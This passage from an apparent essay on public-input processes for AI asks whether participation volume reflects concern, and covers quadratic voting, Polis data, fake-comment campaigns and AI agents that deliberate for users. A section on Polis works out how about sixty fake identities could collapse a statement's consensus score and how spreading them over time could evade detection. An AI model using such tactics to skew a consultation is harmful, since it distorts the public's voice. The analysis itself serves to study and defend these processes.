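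People use rating scales differently, so one person's "extremely important" may be another's "moderately important". A budget stops people from calling everything important, but it doesn't make their answers comparable. In the earlier example, someone who cared 3 about fares and 4 about safety cast six and eight votes. A campaigner who cares ten times as much about both would also cast six and eight. Someone with a mild interest in fares and none in anything else would spend the whole budget on fares and outvote the campaigner there by ten to six.

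Defenders can reply that the purpose of an equal budget is fairness. It gives people equal influence and lets them decide where to use it, so nobody has to judge whose feelings are stronger. This defence is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that the option with the most votes has the greatest total benefit. The 2026 Inclusive.AI paper itself warns that quadratic voting may give smaller groups more weight than their share of the population.

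Budgets are also harder to understand than scales. Cavaillé and colleagues showed their quadratic voters a 90-second video, and 6% of them dropped out, compared with 1% in the other conditions. Quarfoot and colleagues found no such difference. If all of the 6% supported a proposal that split everyone else evenly, its true support would be 53%, so dropouts cause only a small error even in the worst case. Party, ideology and other recorded traits didn't predict who left. But a public website might well lose more people than a survey panel, and those who stay may use shortcuts. Cavaillé and colleagues note that people with too few credits may cut votes at random to stay within the budget.

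A person's votes also depend on what else is on the list, including how many statements cover the same subject. A taxi driver who cares only about fares can cast ten votes if the list has one statement about them. If it has four, he can cast five votes on each, or 20 in total. Cavaillé and colleagues haven't tested how their results would change with a different list, such as one that included a wealth tax.

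This problem would be worse in a Polis-style conversation, where the list grows as people write. Participants would have to decide how many credits to save for statements nobody had written yet. The budget would also have to grow with the list, since 100 credits wouldn't cover even one vote on each of the 275 statements in Collective Constitutional AI. And people might not spend any credits on a statement they expected to pass easily, so a convener looking for common ground would miss it. Keeping the ordinary agree and disagree buttons next to the budget would help, because participants could support a statement without spending credits.

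An equal budget does nothing for people who never join. In an open process, it can also count intensity twice, as a pooled tally can. If people with intense views are twice as likely to join as people with mild ones, self-selection doubles their relative weight before anyone spends a credit. A convener who wants to give each person the same budget therefore has good reason to recruit a sample instead of posting an open link.

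## Does taking part more mean caring more?

Few conveners give participants voting budgets. Most have only a record of who joined and how many votes each person cast, which defenders of open processes treat as a rough measure of how much people care. Whether they are right is an empirical question that the evidence so far only partly settles.

### A test for hidden weight

Suppose that a person's weight in the result is her stake multiplied by her *ease*, meaning anything that makes her take part more without giving her a larger stake. Free time adds to ease, as do a good internet connection, a liking for surveys and having heard of the process in the first place. Write *sᵢ* for person *i*'s stake, *eᵢ* for her ease, and *xᵢ* for her opinion, which is 1 if she supports side A and 0 if she supports side B. Side A's share of the result is then

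participation result = Σ *sᵢeᵢxᵢ* / Σ *sᵢeᵢ*

If only stakes counted, it would be

stake-weighted result = Σ *sᵢxᵢ* / Σ *sᵢ*

The first minus the second equals

cov(*e*, *x*) / mean(*e*)

where both the covariance and the mean count each person in proportion to her stake. The result is therefore wrong to the extent that people on one side find it easier to take part than people on the other.

In a hypothetical process with two camps of 50 people, each member of camp A has a stake of 2 and an ease of 1, and each member of camp B has a stake of 1 and an ease of 3. Camp A holds 100 of the 150 units of stake, or two thirds. But its weight is 50 × 2 × 1 = 100 and camp B's is 50 × 1 × 3 = 150, so camp A gets only 40% of the result. In the formula, the covariance of −4/9 divided by the mean ease of 5/3 gives −4/15, or about −27 percentage points, which is the drop from 67% to 40%.

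A headcount, which ignores stakes, would have given camp A 50%, so participation does worse here. Participation would have done better if camp B's advantage in ease had been smaller than camp A's twofold advantage in stake. A convener choosing between the two methods would need to know which advantage is larger.

Differences in how easy it is to take part, like differences in volume, do not distort the result when they are spread evenly over both sides. Otherwise they can distort it even if people who care more do take part more. Suppose that within each camp, people with twice the stake cast twice as many votes, but members of camp B cast three times as many votes as members of camp A with the same stake. Stake would predict volume perfectly within each camp, yet camp A could hold two-thirds of the total stake and get only 40% of the votes.

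The formula works equally well with intensity in place of stake. It also doesn't depend on any theory of why people take part, since ease can be defined as weight divided by stake. This definition fails for people who take part with no stake, because it would mean dividing by zero.

### Volume in 119 Polis conversations

The best data on volume come from Gelauff, who searched the web for Polis conversations with public records and collected 271. Gelauff dropped those that had fewer than 100 voters, lacked a single clear period of activity or had other problems in the data. The remaining 119 contain about 6.5 million votes on some 43,500 statements. They aren't a random sample of all Polis conversations, because someone had to have mentioned each one online and published its data.

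The table gives the spread of participants' behaviour in their first session. Each row ranks people separately, so a column doesn't describe one kind of person.

| | 10th percentile | 25th | 50th | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 1 | 6 | 28 | 63 | 136 |
| Time spent | 0 seconds | 49 seconds | 4 minutes | 11 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Share of votes that were passes | 0% | 0% | 9.5% | 24.5% | 47.4% |

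The average participant cast about 58 votes over the whole conversation, roughly twice the median for a first session. The most active tenth of participants each cast 136 or more, so together they must have cast at least 24% of all votes. At least a quarter of participants cast fewer than the seven votes that Polis usually requires before placing someone in an opinion group.

If the number of votes people cast were proportional to how much they cared, the person at the 90th percentile would care almost five times as much as the median person and 23 times as much as the person at the 25th. This is possible, because some people care a great deal about things that barely interest others. But half of the participants finished within about four minutes, and the argument that people who make the effort to vote must care more is weak when voting takes so little effort.

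Passes are another reason to doubt that taking part more means caring more. For a tenth of participants, passes made up nearly half or more of their votes. Someone who passes on fifty of a hundred statements has a high volume but has expressed an opinion on only half of them.

Coming back or writing a statement takes more effort than pressing a button, so these may be better signs that someone cares. However, only about 8.5% of participants returned and 15.8% wrote a statement. The true return rate may be higher, since cookies miss anyone who switches devices. The median gap before a return was 15 hours, but many people came back after one to three hours, which may just have been a long break. Returns also cluster at multiples of 24 hours. Gelauff finds that daily routine is enough to explain this, since people tend to be free at the same time each day.

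#### Short lists and long lists

The median exhaustible conversation had 85 statements, and the median open-ended one had 208. The median participant cast 33 votes in exhaustible conversations and 27 in open-ended ones, and spent 226 seconds in both.

People are unlikely to care a fifth more about subjects that happen to have shorter lists of statements. Polis displays the number of statements left, and Gelauff suggests that people who have nearly finished may try to complete the set. A convener who keeps the list short may therefore get more votes without people being any more interested.

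However, this comparison is observational, and Gelauff sorted the conversations by the share of statements that participants completed. Persistent people complete more, so a conversation that attracted them was more likely to count as exhaustible. Some of the gap between 33 and 27 may therefore come from the sorting. Another calculation in the paper, which seems to count each conversation equally, gives a wider gap of 33.8 votes to 23.5 but relies on the same sorting.

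Across all the conversations in the paper, however, a list that is 10% longer goes with about 2% more votes per participant. At that rate, going from 85 statements to 208 should raise the number of votes by about 19%, but it was 18% lower. Both patterns could be real if extra statements give people more to vote on but a list that seems endless discourages them. Either way, how much people vote seems to depend partly on the list.

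Short lists of statements also limit volume. Nobody can cast 136 votes in a conversation with 85 statements, however much they care. In the exhaustible conversations, about a third of participants answered every statement available to them, so we can't tell how many more votes they would have cast.

A smaller finding suggests that ease of voting varies with opinion. Among statements of similar length and controversy, participants took about 10% longer to vote when they disagreed with the majority than when they agreed with it. Someone who was in the minority on every statement, and stayed as long as everyone else, would cast about 9% fewer votes. Most people are in the minority only some of the time, so the real effect is probably smaller. Still, it means people with unpopular opinions cast fewer votes for a reason that has no obvious connection with their stake in the issue. They might also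 take longer because they care more about those statements.

The exported files record the time, voter, statement and value of each vote, but not how strongly the voter felt, so we can't tell from them whether people who vote more also care more.

### An experiment on Facebook

A randomised experiment can show whether the volume of participation changes when the people stay the same. For *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) worked with an American racial justice organisation and advertised its posts to about a million Facebook users. Some users saw a post without comments, and others saw the same post with two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. The comments came from real users who had responded to the posts earlier.

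Opposing comments raised the number of reactions, comments and shares by about 43% compared with no comments, while supportive ones had little effect. Users were randomly assigned to what they saw, so those who saw opposing comments can't have cared 43% more to begin with. Reading the comments may have made some people care more, but it didn't change what anybody had at stake.

Polis has no comment section, so the size of the effect doesn't apply there, but the same kind of effect might. A participant who sees an infuriating statement third may keep voting for longer than one who sees it thirtieth or not at all.

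The study also shows that which group looks most active can depend on which activity the convener counts. In an earlier round of advertising to about 135,000 users, people in conservative areas commented more often than people in progressive areas but used one-click reactions such as "like" and "angry" less often. Conservative areas would therefore seem to care more about the posts if the convener counted comments, but less if she counted reactions. The same problem arises in Polis with votes and statements, and nobody has established how many votes show as much interest as one written statement.

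### Interested people do take part more

The participation view has better support on a simpler point, that people interested in politics are more willing to join in. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 members of an online panel in Germany. Respondents read descriptions of tasks in an organised public discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Each saw three tasks that AI would carry out and three that human moderators would, then rated their interest in taking part from 1 to 7.

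For each extra point of political interest, on a similar seven-point scale, people were 0.13 points more willing, so the most interested were about 0.8 points more willing than the least interested. Income, education, having young children and having taken part in similar activities before made no clear difference. People with full-time jobs were slightly more willing than the rest, although they presumably have less time.

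If those answers predicted behaviour, they would be good news for open processes, because participation would depend on interest rather than resources. But *need for cognition*, which is how much people enjoy tasks that require hard thinking, predicted willingness at least as well as political interest did. Someone who enjoys such tasks can enjoy a discussion whatever its subject, so by the test above this trait counts as ease of taking part.

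Respondents also only had to say that they were willing. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest this may be why resources seemed not to matter, since time and money may make a difference only when people have to spend them. According to *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity* (2019), the organisers of an online discussion in Singapore invited more than 1,200 people who had agreed to join, but only 510 logged in at least once. Those 510 were younger, richer, better educated and more often male than the population as a whole.

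#### Attitudes to AI as a barrier

For alignment assemblies, the most important result of the German survey may be that people were on average 0.30 points less willing to take part if AI carried out the task. The gap was larger among people who saw AI as risky. Holding other attitudes at their average, it was about 0.47 points for someone one standard deviation above the average on perceived risk, and about 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation below.

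If a convener uses AI to moderate or summarise a discussion about how AI should behave, the people who worry most about AI have an extra reason to stay away, even though they may well think they have more at stake than anyone. A process that runs on AI could therefore add to the surplus of AI optimists that some of OpenAI's grant teams found online.

#### How many interested people are active?

Shearer, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,393 American adults in 2025 for the Pew Research Center study *How Americans Are Engaged With News, Politics, Religion and Civic Life*. They sorted respondents into four groups based on 19 questions about voting, volunteering, religious services, following the news and similar activities. Because inactive people also tend not to answer surveys, the team offered paper and telephone versions and contacted people repeatedly.

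The first two columns of figures come from the study. The last follows from them by multiplication.

| Group | Share of adults | Highly interested in politics | Share of all highly interested adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilizers, the most active | 9% | 58% | 18% |
| Connectors, active mainly in community life | 28% | 43% | 42% |
| Spectators, who follow the news but do little else | 31% | 28% | 30% |
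| Outsiders, the least active | 31% | 9% | 10% |

Interest and activity are strongly linked. Mobilizers, the most active group, are more than six times as likely as Outsiders to be highly interested in politics. But they are a small group, so more than four fifths of highly interested Americans are outside it, and about 40% are in the two least active groups. A convener who hears mainly from Mobilizers will therefore miss most of the people who care about politics.

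Mobilizers also tend to have more money and education than other Americans, while about half of Outsiders have no education beyond high school. Because interest and resources go together, comparing the groups can't separate their effects. Taking part may also make people more interested.

Opinion also varies with activity. Only 26% of Mobilizers call their views moderate, compared with 48% of Outsiders, so a process that attracts Mobilizers will include too few moderates if each person should count equally. Their share might still be right if people should count according to how much they care, but only if moderates care less by the right amount. Shearer and colleagues didn't set out to measure that. They asked about interest in politics in general, and someone who finds politics dull may feel very strongly about whether a chatbot should give her daughter dieting advice.

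### Money, education and hearing about it

Resources matter a good deal in studies of what people do rather than what they say they would do. Pew Research Center's *The Internet and Civic Engagement* (2009) used an August 2008 survey to compare five political activities that people could do either online or offline, such as signing a petition or contacting an official. It counted people as active if they had done at least two in the past year. Offline, 18% of people with incomes under $20,000 were active, compared with 45% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. Online, the figures were 8% and 35%.

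The groups' relative weight depends on the ratio between their activity rates. The richer group was 2.5 times as likely to be active offline and 4.4 times as likely online, although the difference was 27 percentage points in both cases. Part of the online gap was due to internet access, which only about half of the poorer group had, compared with over 90% of the richer one. Among internet users alone, the shares active online work out at roughly 16% of the poorer group and 38% of the richer one, a ratio of about 2.4.

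Schlozman, Verba and Brady (2010), in *Weapon of the Strong?*, analysed the same survey and similarly concluded that, even among people with internet access, political acts were as unequal by socio-economic status online as offline. Young internet users weren't especially active. The web had reduced the shortage of very young adults among participants mainly because so many of them were online.

Participation seems to be less unequal when it takes less money or effort. In the 2008 survey, 36% of the richest group and 9% of the poorest had given money to a political cause, but for gifts of $50 or less the figures were 8% and 5%. Pew Research Center's *Civic Engagement* likewise found smaller income differences on social networking sites than in traditional political activities, though better-educated people were still more active there. Since voting in Polis takes almost no effort, income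 may have less effect on how many votes people cast than on whether they reach the page.

To see how much this could distort a result, suppose richer and poorer people are equally numerous and have equal stakes in a decision. A proposal has the support of 60% of the poorer group and 40% of the richer one, so true support is 50%. If 8% of the poorer group and 35% of the richer group take part, support among participants is about 44%. If the poorer group also has twice as much at stake, support weighted by stake rises to 53%, while support among participants stays at 44%. These differences in participation don't distort the result on questions where the two groups think alike, as Verba's voters and non-voters often did.

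People have to know that a process exists before they can decide whether it is worth their time. On Better Reykjavik, a platform run by the city of Reykjavik, residents can propose and debate ideas. *Online tools for public engagement* (2016) describes a survey in which 43% of university-educated residents had heard of the platform, compared with 16% of those with only a primary education. If everyone who had heard of it were equally likely to join, graduates would have 2.7 times as much weight per person as the other group, whatever either group cared about. *Online platforms of public participation* (2020) reports that people with degrees, people with higher salaries and people aged 36 to 55 were over-represented on the platform. Awareness could partly reflect caring, because people who follow city politics are more likely to come across the platform, but it surely also depends on advertising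 and social circles.

#### Who speaks when zoning is on the agenda

The largest recent dataset on actual participation covers city council meetings, which are more demanding than an online vote. For *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) transcribed over 25,000 meetings in 115 Californian cities and matched more than 100,000 speakers to voter records. About one registered voter in a thousand speaks in a given year, and most of those speakers address more than one meeting.

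Participation surges when land use and zoning are on the agenda, which is some of the best evidence that people take part because they care. A resident's income and education are much the same from one meeting to the next, so they can't explain why she attends a meeting about a zoning dispute but not one about the library budget. Organised groups may explain some of the surge, since they can mobilise their members for particular votes.

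Evidence on who speaks is less encouraging. Homeowners have an obvious stake in many council decisions. After accounting for the other traits in the records, homeowners had about 14% higher odds of speaking, while white non-Hispanic people had about 76% higher odds. Ethnicity isn't a plausible measure of a person's stake in a council's work. Home ownership is only one kind of stake, though, and renters can have just as much to lose from a housing decision.

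Most of these cities allowed people to speak remotely during the pandemic, and 61 later went back to in-person comments only. Martin and Venugopal found that fewer people spoke afterwards, but the mix of speakers didn't clearly change, except perhaps in age. If the extra effort mainly put off people who cared little, those who still came would care more on average, but voter records can't show whether they did.

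### The study that would settle it

A brief search found no study that measures both how much people care and how much they take part, in the same people and on the same question, though one may exist. The survey experiment by Cavaillé and colleagues came fairly close, because it compared budgeted votes with donations and letters from the same respondents. But every respondent answered a fixed set of questions, so participation volume could not vary.

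A suitable study could begin with a random sample of 4,000 adults who complete a paid survey before they hear about any consultation. They would give their opinions on statements about several subjects and report facts that indicate their stakes, such as whether they use chatbots for medical questions. Each person would also get the same number of credits to allocate to the subjects they feel strongly about. The researchers would then invite the whole sample to an unpaid, open conversation on each subject, with login required to take part.

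Inviting the same people to several conversations would help to separate caring from ease. Write *wᵢ₁* and *wᵢ₂* for the votes that person *i* casts in two conversations. If her ease is the same in both, it cancels out, and

*wᵢ₁* / *wᵢ₂* = *sᵢ₁* / *sᵢ₂*

If taking part more means caring more, a nurse who spent her credits on six votes about medical advice and two about political neutrality should cast about three times as many votes in the first conversation as in the second. If she casts forty in each, her volume probably reflects her habits more than how much she cares about the subject.

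The researchers could also randomly vary how easy it is to take part. They might give some people a list of 80 statements and others a list of 200, or send reminders to only half of the sample. Any difference in volume would come from the design, because the groups would care equally to begin with. The experiment would also show whether the gap between 33 and 27 votes in the Polis data was real. Answering questions about how much they care may itself prompt people to join, so a random half of the sample should get those questions only after the conversations close.

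Finally, the researchers would compare three figures for each statement: support in the pooled tally, support when every participant counts once, and stake-weighted support across all 4,000 people, including those who never joined. If the pooled tally were usually closer to stake-weighted support than the per-person figure was, volume would be a useful indicator of stakes. They could repeat the comparison using intensity instead of stake, and the answers might differ. If a tenth of the sample joined a conversation, those 400 participants would be enough to estimate the correlation between caring and volume to within about 0.1.

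Conveners can already run a modest version of this test in Polis by adding a meta-statement such as "I earn part of my income from driving" and checking whether people who agree with it cast more votes than the rest. This would show whether the participants with the most at stake were also the most active, but it would not cover drivers who never opened the link.

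## Can participation be organised, faked or automated?

The study proposed above would require people to log in so that nobody could be counted twice. Many open processes have no such check. Participation can show how strongly people feel only if it takes some time or effort and one person can't pass for several, and neither condition is guaranteed online.

### Four ways to change the count

In the earlier example, where voting took people between zero and ten minutes, six of the 60 people with a mild preference voted, and eight of the 40 with a strong preference did.

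If an organisation sends the mild side's supporters a link that halves the time they need to vote, twelve of them now vote and their side wins 12 to 8. All twelve are real people expressing opinions they hold, but the result now depends partly on which side is organised.

If the convener instead pays everybody enough to make voting worth ten minutes of their time, all 100 people vote and the mild side wins by 60 to 40. The vote no longer shows how strongly people feel, but it includes people who couldn't otherwise spare the time. Defenders of equal weight would welcome this headcount. Paying people to support one side is harder to defend, because they may vote that way only for the money.

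When one person votes under several identities, the count doesn't even show how many people are on each side. If one of the six mild voters votes five times, her side wins 10 to 8.

Software that answers for people removes the effort of voting. If everyone has it, all 100 people vote and the result is again 60 to 40. If only the mild side has it, that side wins 60 to 8. A convener who sees only the totals can't tell which of these happened.

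### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging more for faster access. It received more than 22 million comments. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

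Arbel's Associated Press article *New York Attorney General* (2021) breaks down the total. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced over 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million against it. About 1.6 million more, also against repeal, came from a source investigators couldn't identify.

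The industry group therefore paid about 50 cents per fake comment. The group hoped to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, according to the attorney general's report, quoted in Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*.

Most of the campaign's comments were supposed to come from people who had agreed to send them. Advertisers offered rewards such as discounted children's films in return for personal information, and placed a request to oppose net neutrality next to the offer. Even people who did agree might have been more interested in the reward than in internet regulation.

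But the firms that were supposed to collect people's consent largely invented it. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes a small advertising company that claimed to have persuaded more than 1.5 million people. It had copied about 1.4 million of the names from stolen records posted online. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, but she criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs.

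The fake comments were split fairly evenly, with about 8.5 million for repeal and 9.3 million against, so their main effect on a headcount was to hide what real people thought. If there were four million genuine comments and 80% of them opposed repeal, adding the fake ones would lower the share opposed to about 57%.

### Do agencies count mass comments?

US agencies have to consider the relevant material in public comments and respond to any significant issue, but officially the comments don't count as votes. In Federal News Network's *Agencies are looking for effective ways to deal with mass comments*, an interviewee explains that an agency with 50,000 nearly identical comments needs to address their content only once, though it may mention how many there were.

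The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguishes mass comments from comments written by software and comments submitted under someone else's name. ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) recommends software that groups identical comments, but says published totals should include the duplicates. It doesn't regard mass participation as a problem in itself, and it takes no position on how much weight agencies should give to the number of comments.

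*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* calls the alarm about fake comments "over-wrought" and says it rests on a misunderstanding of the rulemaking procedure. If officials look only for facts and arguments, a million copies of a letter add nothing to the first, whether or not they are genuine. *Against Bot Democracy* similarly argues that treating a copied message as new evidence counts the original twice.

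Ignoring how many people sent the same comment is right when an agency is collecting facts, but not when it is collecting preferences. If 50,000 people sign the same letter, they have made one argument but expressed 50,000 preferences. Input processes on AI often ask what people want, so their conveners can't ignore numbers as easily as an agency that is looking for new information.

The number of comments may also influence officials who aren't supposed to count them. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7 to 5 against proposed fees on new gas heaters. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times investigation, found that more than 20,000 opposing comments had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for comment campaigns. The board's agenda items usually attract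 only a handful of comments. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages.

Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the comments were fake, and it isn't clear what AI did in the campaign. The board also had other reasons to hesitate, including a federal prosecutor's warning of a legal challenge. The headline therefore overstates the evidence. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers have since asked for an investigation.

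#### Organising as evidence of concern

Defenders of mass campaigns reply that organising is a normal part of politics and shows that people care. The Center for Progressive Reform sees waves of millions of comments as a sign of the public's "hunger to participate", and says it is a red herring to point out that rulemaking isn't a plebiscite. A joint statement in Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* says that agencies must not treat comments from the public like fraudulent ones. The Regulatory Review's *Preventing Mass Comment Wars* (2021) argues instead that agencies can welcome participation while discouraging mass comments.

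The defence is most convincing when an organisation depends on its own members. A drivers' association that gets 500 members to comment must first persuade them that the issue matters, and members who give up their evenings to recruit others show that they care about it. The association may also reach people who would otherwise never have heard of the consultation.

The defence is much weaker when a few funders buy the responses. The broadband industry's $4.2 million in spending shows that the industry cared about net neutrality, but not that 8.5 million people did. People with no organisation to represent them may care just as much but send nothing.

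Knowing how many people a campaign had asked would help conveners. CiviClick's chief executive says the company contacted more than half a million people, so 20,000 messages would be a response rate of at most 4% if each person sent one. Responses from 500 of an association's 600 members would be a smaller total but much better evidence of concern within the group.

### What a browser cookie can't show

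Polis lets people vote without logging in, according to The Computational Democracy Project, but by default asks them to log in with a Facebook or Twitter account when they write a statement. Conveners can remove that prompt. Because Polis uses a cookie to recognise people who haven't logged in, one person with two devices looks like two participants. She can also create extra identities on purpose, for example by opening private browser windows.

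One person can use many fake accounts to gain extra influence, which is known as a *Sybil attack*. *What we think about Polis*, a page from the rival platform Agora, says this risk prevents Polis from expanding beyond trusted communities that receive a link to a particular conversation. Agora has an interest in saying so, but the weakness is real.

Seven votes are enough to enter an opinion group and take about a minute at the typical pace in Gelauff's data, so one person could create up to sixty such identities in an hour. The median conversation has 332 participants, 128 statements and about 79 votes per statement. Sixty identities with seven votes each would add an average of about three votes per statement to that conversation.

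Polis's formula for group-aware consensus protects small groups, and it would also protect a group of fake identities. Suppose 79 genuine voters, split into two opinion groups of about equal size, all agree with a statement. Its group-aware consensus is then about 0.95. Three fake disagree votes would lower its support in a pooled tally only to 96%. But if Polis put the fake identities into a third group of their own, that group's estimated agreement would be 1/5, and the statement's group-aware consensus would drop to 0.19.

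The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* says that many attacks would be "trivial to detect" in the data, but doesn't describe them in detail, to avoid speeding up an arms race. The exported file records the time of every vote, so sixty new participants who each cast exactly seven votes within an hour would look suspicious, but a patient attacker could spread the participants over a week and vary their answers.

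Genuine supporters can also arrive all at once. In the largest conversation in Gelauff's data, which the German movement Aufstehen ran for its supporters, 26% of the responses came in the first 24 hours. *Gaming Polis* says it is "extremely valuable" when many people from one camp turn up. That is true for learning what the camp thinks, but not for estimating how common its views are.

Detailed public accounts of attempts to flood a Polis conversation are hard to find. Gelauff excluded two of the 271 collected conversations over concerns about vote integrity, but doesn't explain what happened. These two cases can't show how common the problem is, because a successful attack may leave no obvious trace.

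#### The price of checking identity

A test such as reCAPTCHA can check whether a participant is human, but not whether they have already taken part. Requiring people to log in makes repeat voting harder, but it puts off some genuine participants, such as those who don't want their political opinions linked to an account.

An identity check can distort the result more than the fraud it prevents. If 1,000 people are evenly divided, sixty fake identities raise one side's share from 50% to about 53%. If a login requirement instead deters 10% of that side and 40% of the other, its share rises to 60%.

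A convener with a list of people to invite can send each of them a single-use link, which limits repeat voting without asking for a social media account. Individual links aren't possible when the invitation is open to everyone. Gelauff suggests that conveners consider a stronger login, partly so that they can contact participants again.

### AI agents that take part for people

Even a perfect identity check can't show whether a person answered for herself or had software answer for her. Some researchers now propose making such delegation part of the process. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users and the collective result can change as their users' views change.

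In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested a similar system at Google DeepMind. An agent interviews a person about an AI policy question, then represents them in a discussion with other people's agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and a separate AI model writes and revises the policy.

The team first had agents represent simulated people in 1,000 discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents. The agents agreed so easily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The team then had agents divide a budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another.

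They measured a person's influence by how close the final budget came to the one she wanted. If she wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group gave 25 to each, the differences add up to 40 points. The similarity is 100 minus half of that, or 80.

In 5,947 discussions, again with simulated people, the researchers randomly varied the agents' characteristics. Simulated people had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later in a round also had more influence. Of the five AI models tested, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

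Every agent sent the same number of messages, so participation volume affected the budgets through message length instead. Like a cap on votes, a limit on messages leaves other ways to gain influence. However, a single AI model wrote all the final budgets in this experiment, and another model or a human might give long messages less weight.

#### What people thought of their agents

The team then recruited 746 Americans through Prolific, each of whom tried three processes. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent represented them, and in the third, they gave their views to an AI model that wrote the policy alone. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 when the model wrote the policy alone.

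Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation. That figure matches one of their questionnaires, but on the ten-point ratings the agents closed only a little over half the gap. The experiment didn't include a discussion among humans, and participants were evenly split when asked to compare the agents with such a discussion.

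The less cooperative people's agents were, the more those people tended to like being represented. Uncooperative agents also gained influence in the simulations, so participants would have two reasons to ask for one, and discussions could become contests between stubborn agents. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. People who used AI more and liked it more were more satisfied with all three processes, so agents may do little to attract people who distrust AI.

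Enríquez and colleagues object to delegation on principle. They argue that AI should help citizens take part, because people gain empathy and reconsider their views only when they participate themselves. In the experiment, participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after they spoke for themselves and 13.9 after an agent spoke for them. The small difference suggests that delegation needn't prevent people from changing their minds. But the experiment had no control group that did nothing between the two surveys, so part of both changes may come from people answering a little differently the second time.

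### When answering takes no time

If Ana and Ben in the earlier Polis example both had agents, each agent could vote on all 100 statements. Ben would lose the advantage his free time gave him, including his greater influence on the axes of the map. But the number of votes would no longer be evidence of how much either of them cared.

Ana's agent would also have to guess many of her answers. If 70% of people agree with a statement and agents guess wrongly one time in five, whichever side their users are on, their votes would show 62% support. A complete table of votes could therefore be less accurate than it looks.

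If people used AI agents to participate, influence would depend on who has an agent, how persuasive its model is and how many agents one person can run. If better models cost more, money could replace free time as the source of extra weight. Fake identities would also be easier to create, since a program could do in seconds what takes a person an hour.

A convener can make influence scarce again by limiting it directly. An agent with a fixed budget of voting credits still has to choose between issues, so it needs information about which ones matter most to the person it represents. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets, such as ten messages per agent to use at any point in the discussion, but haven't tested them. Either kind of budget works only if the convener can stop one person from collecting several.
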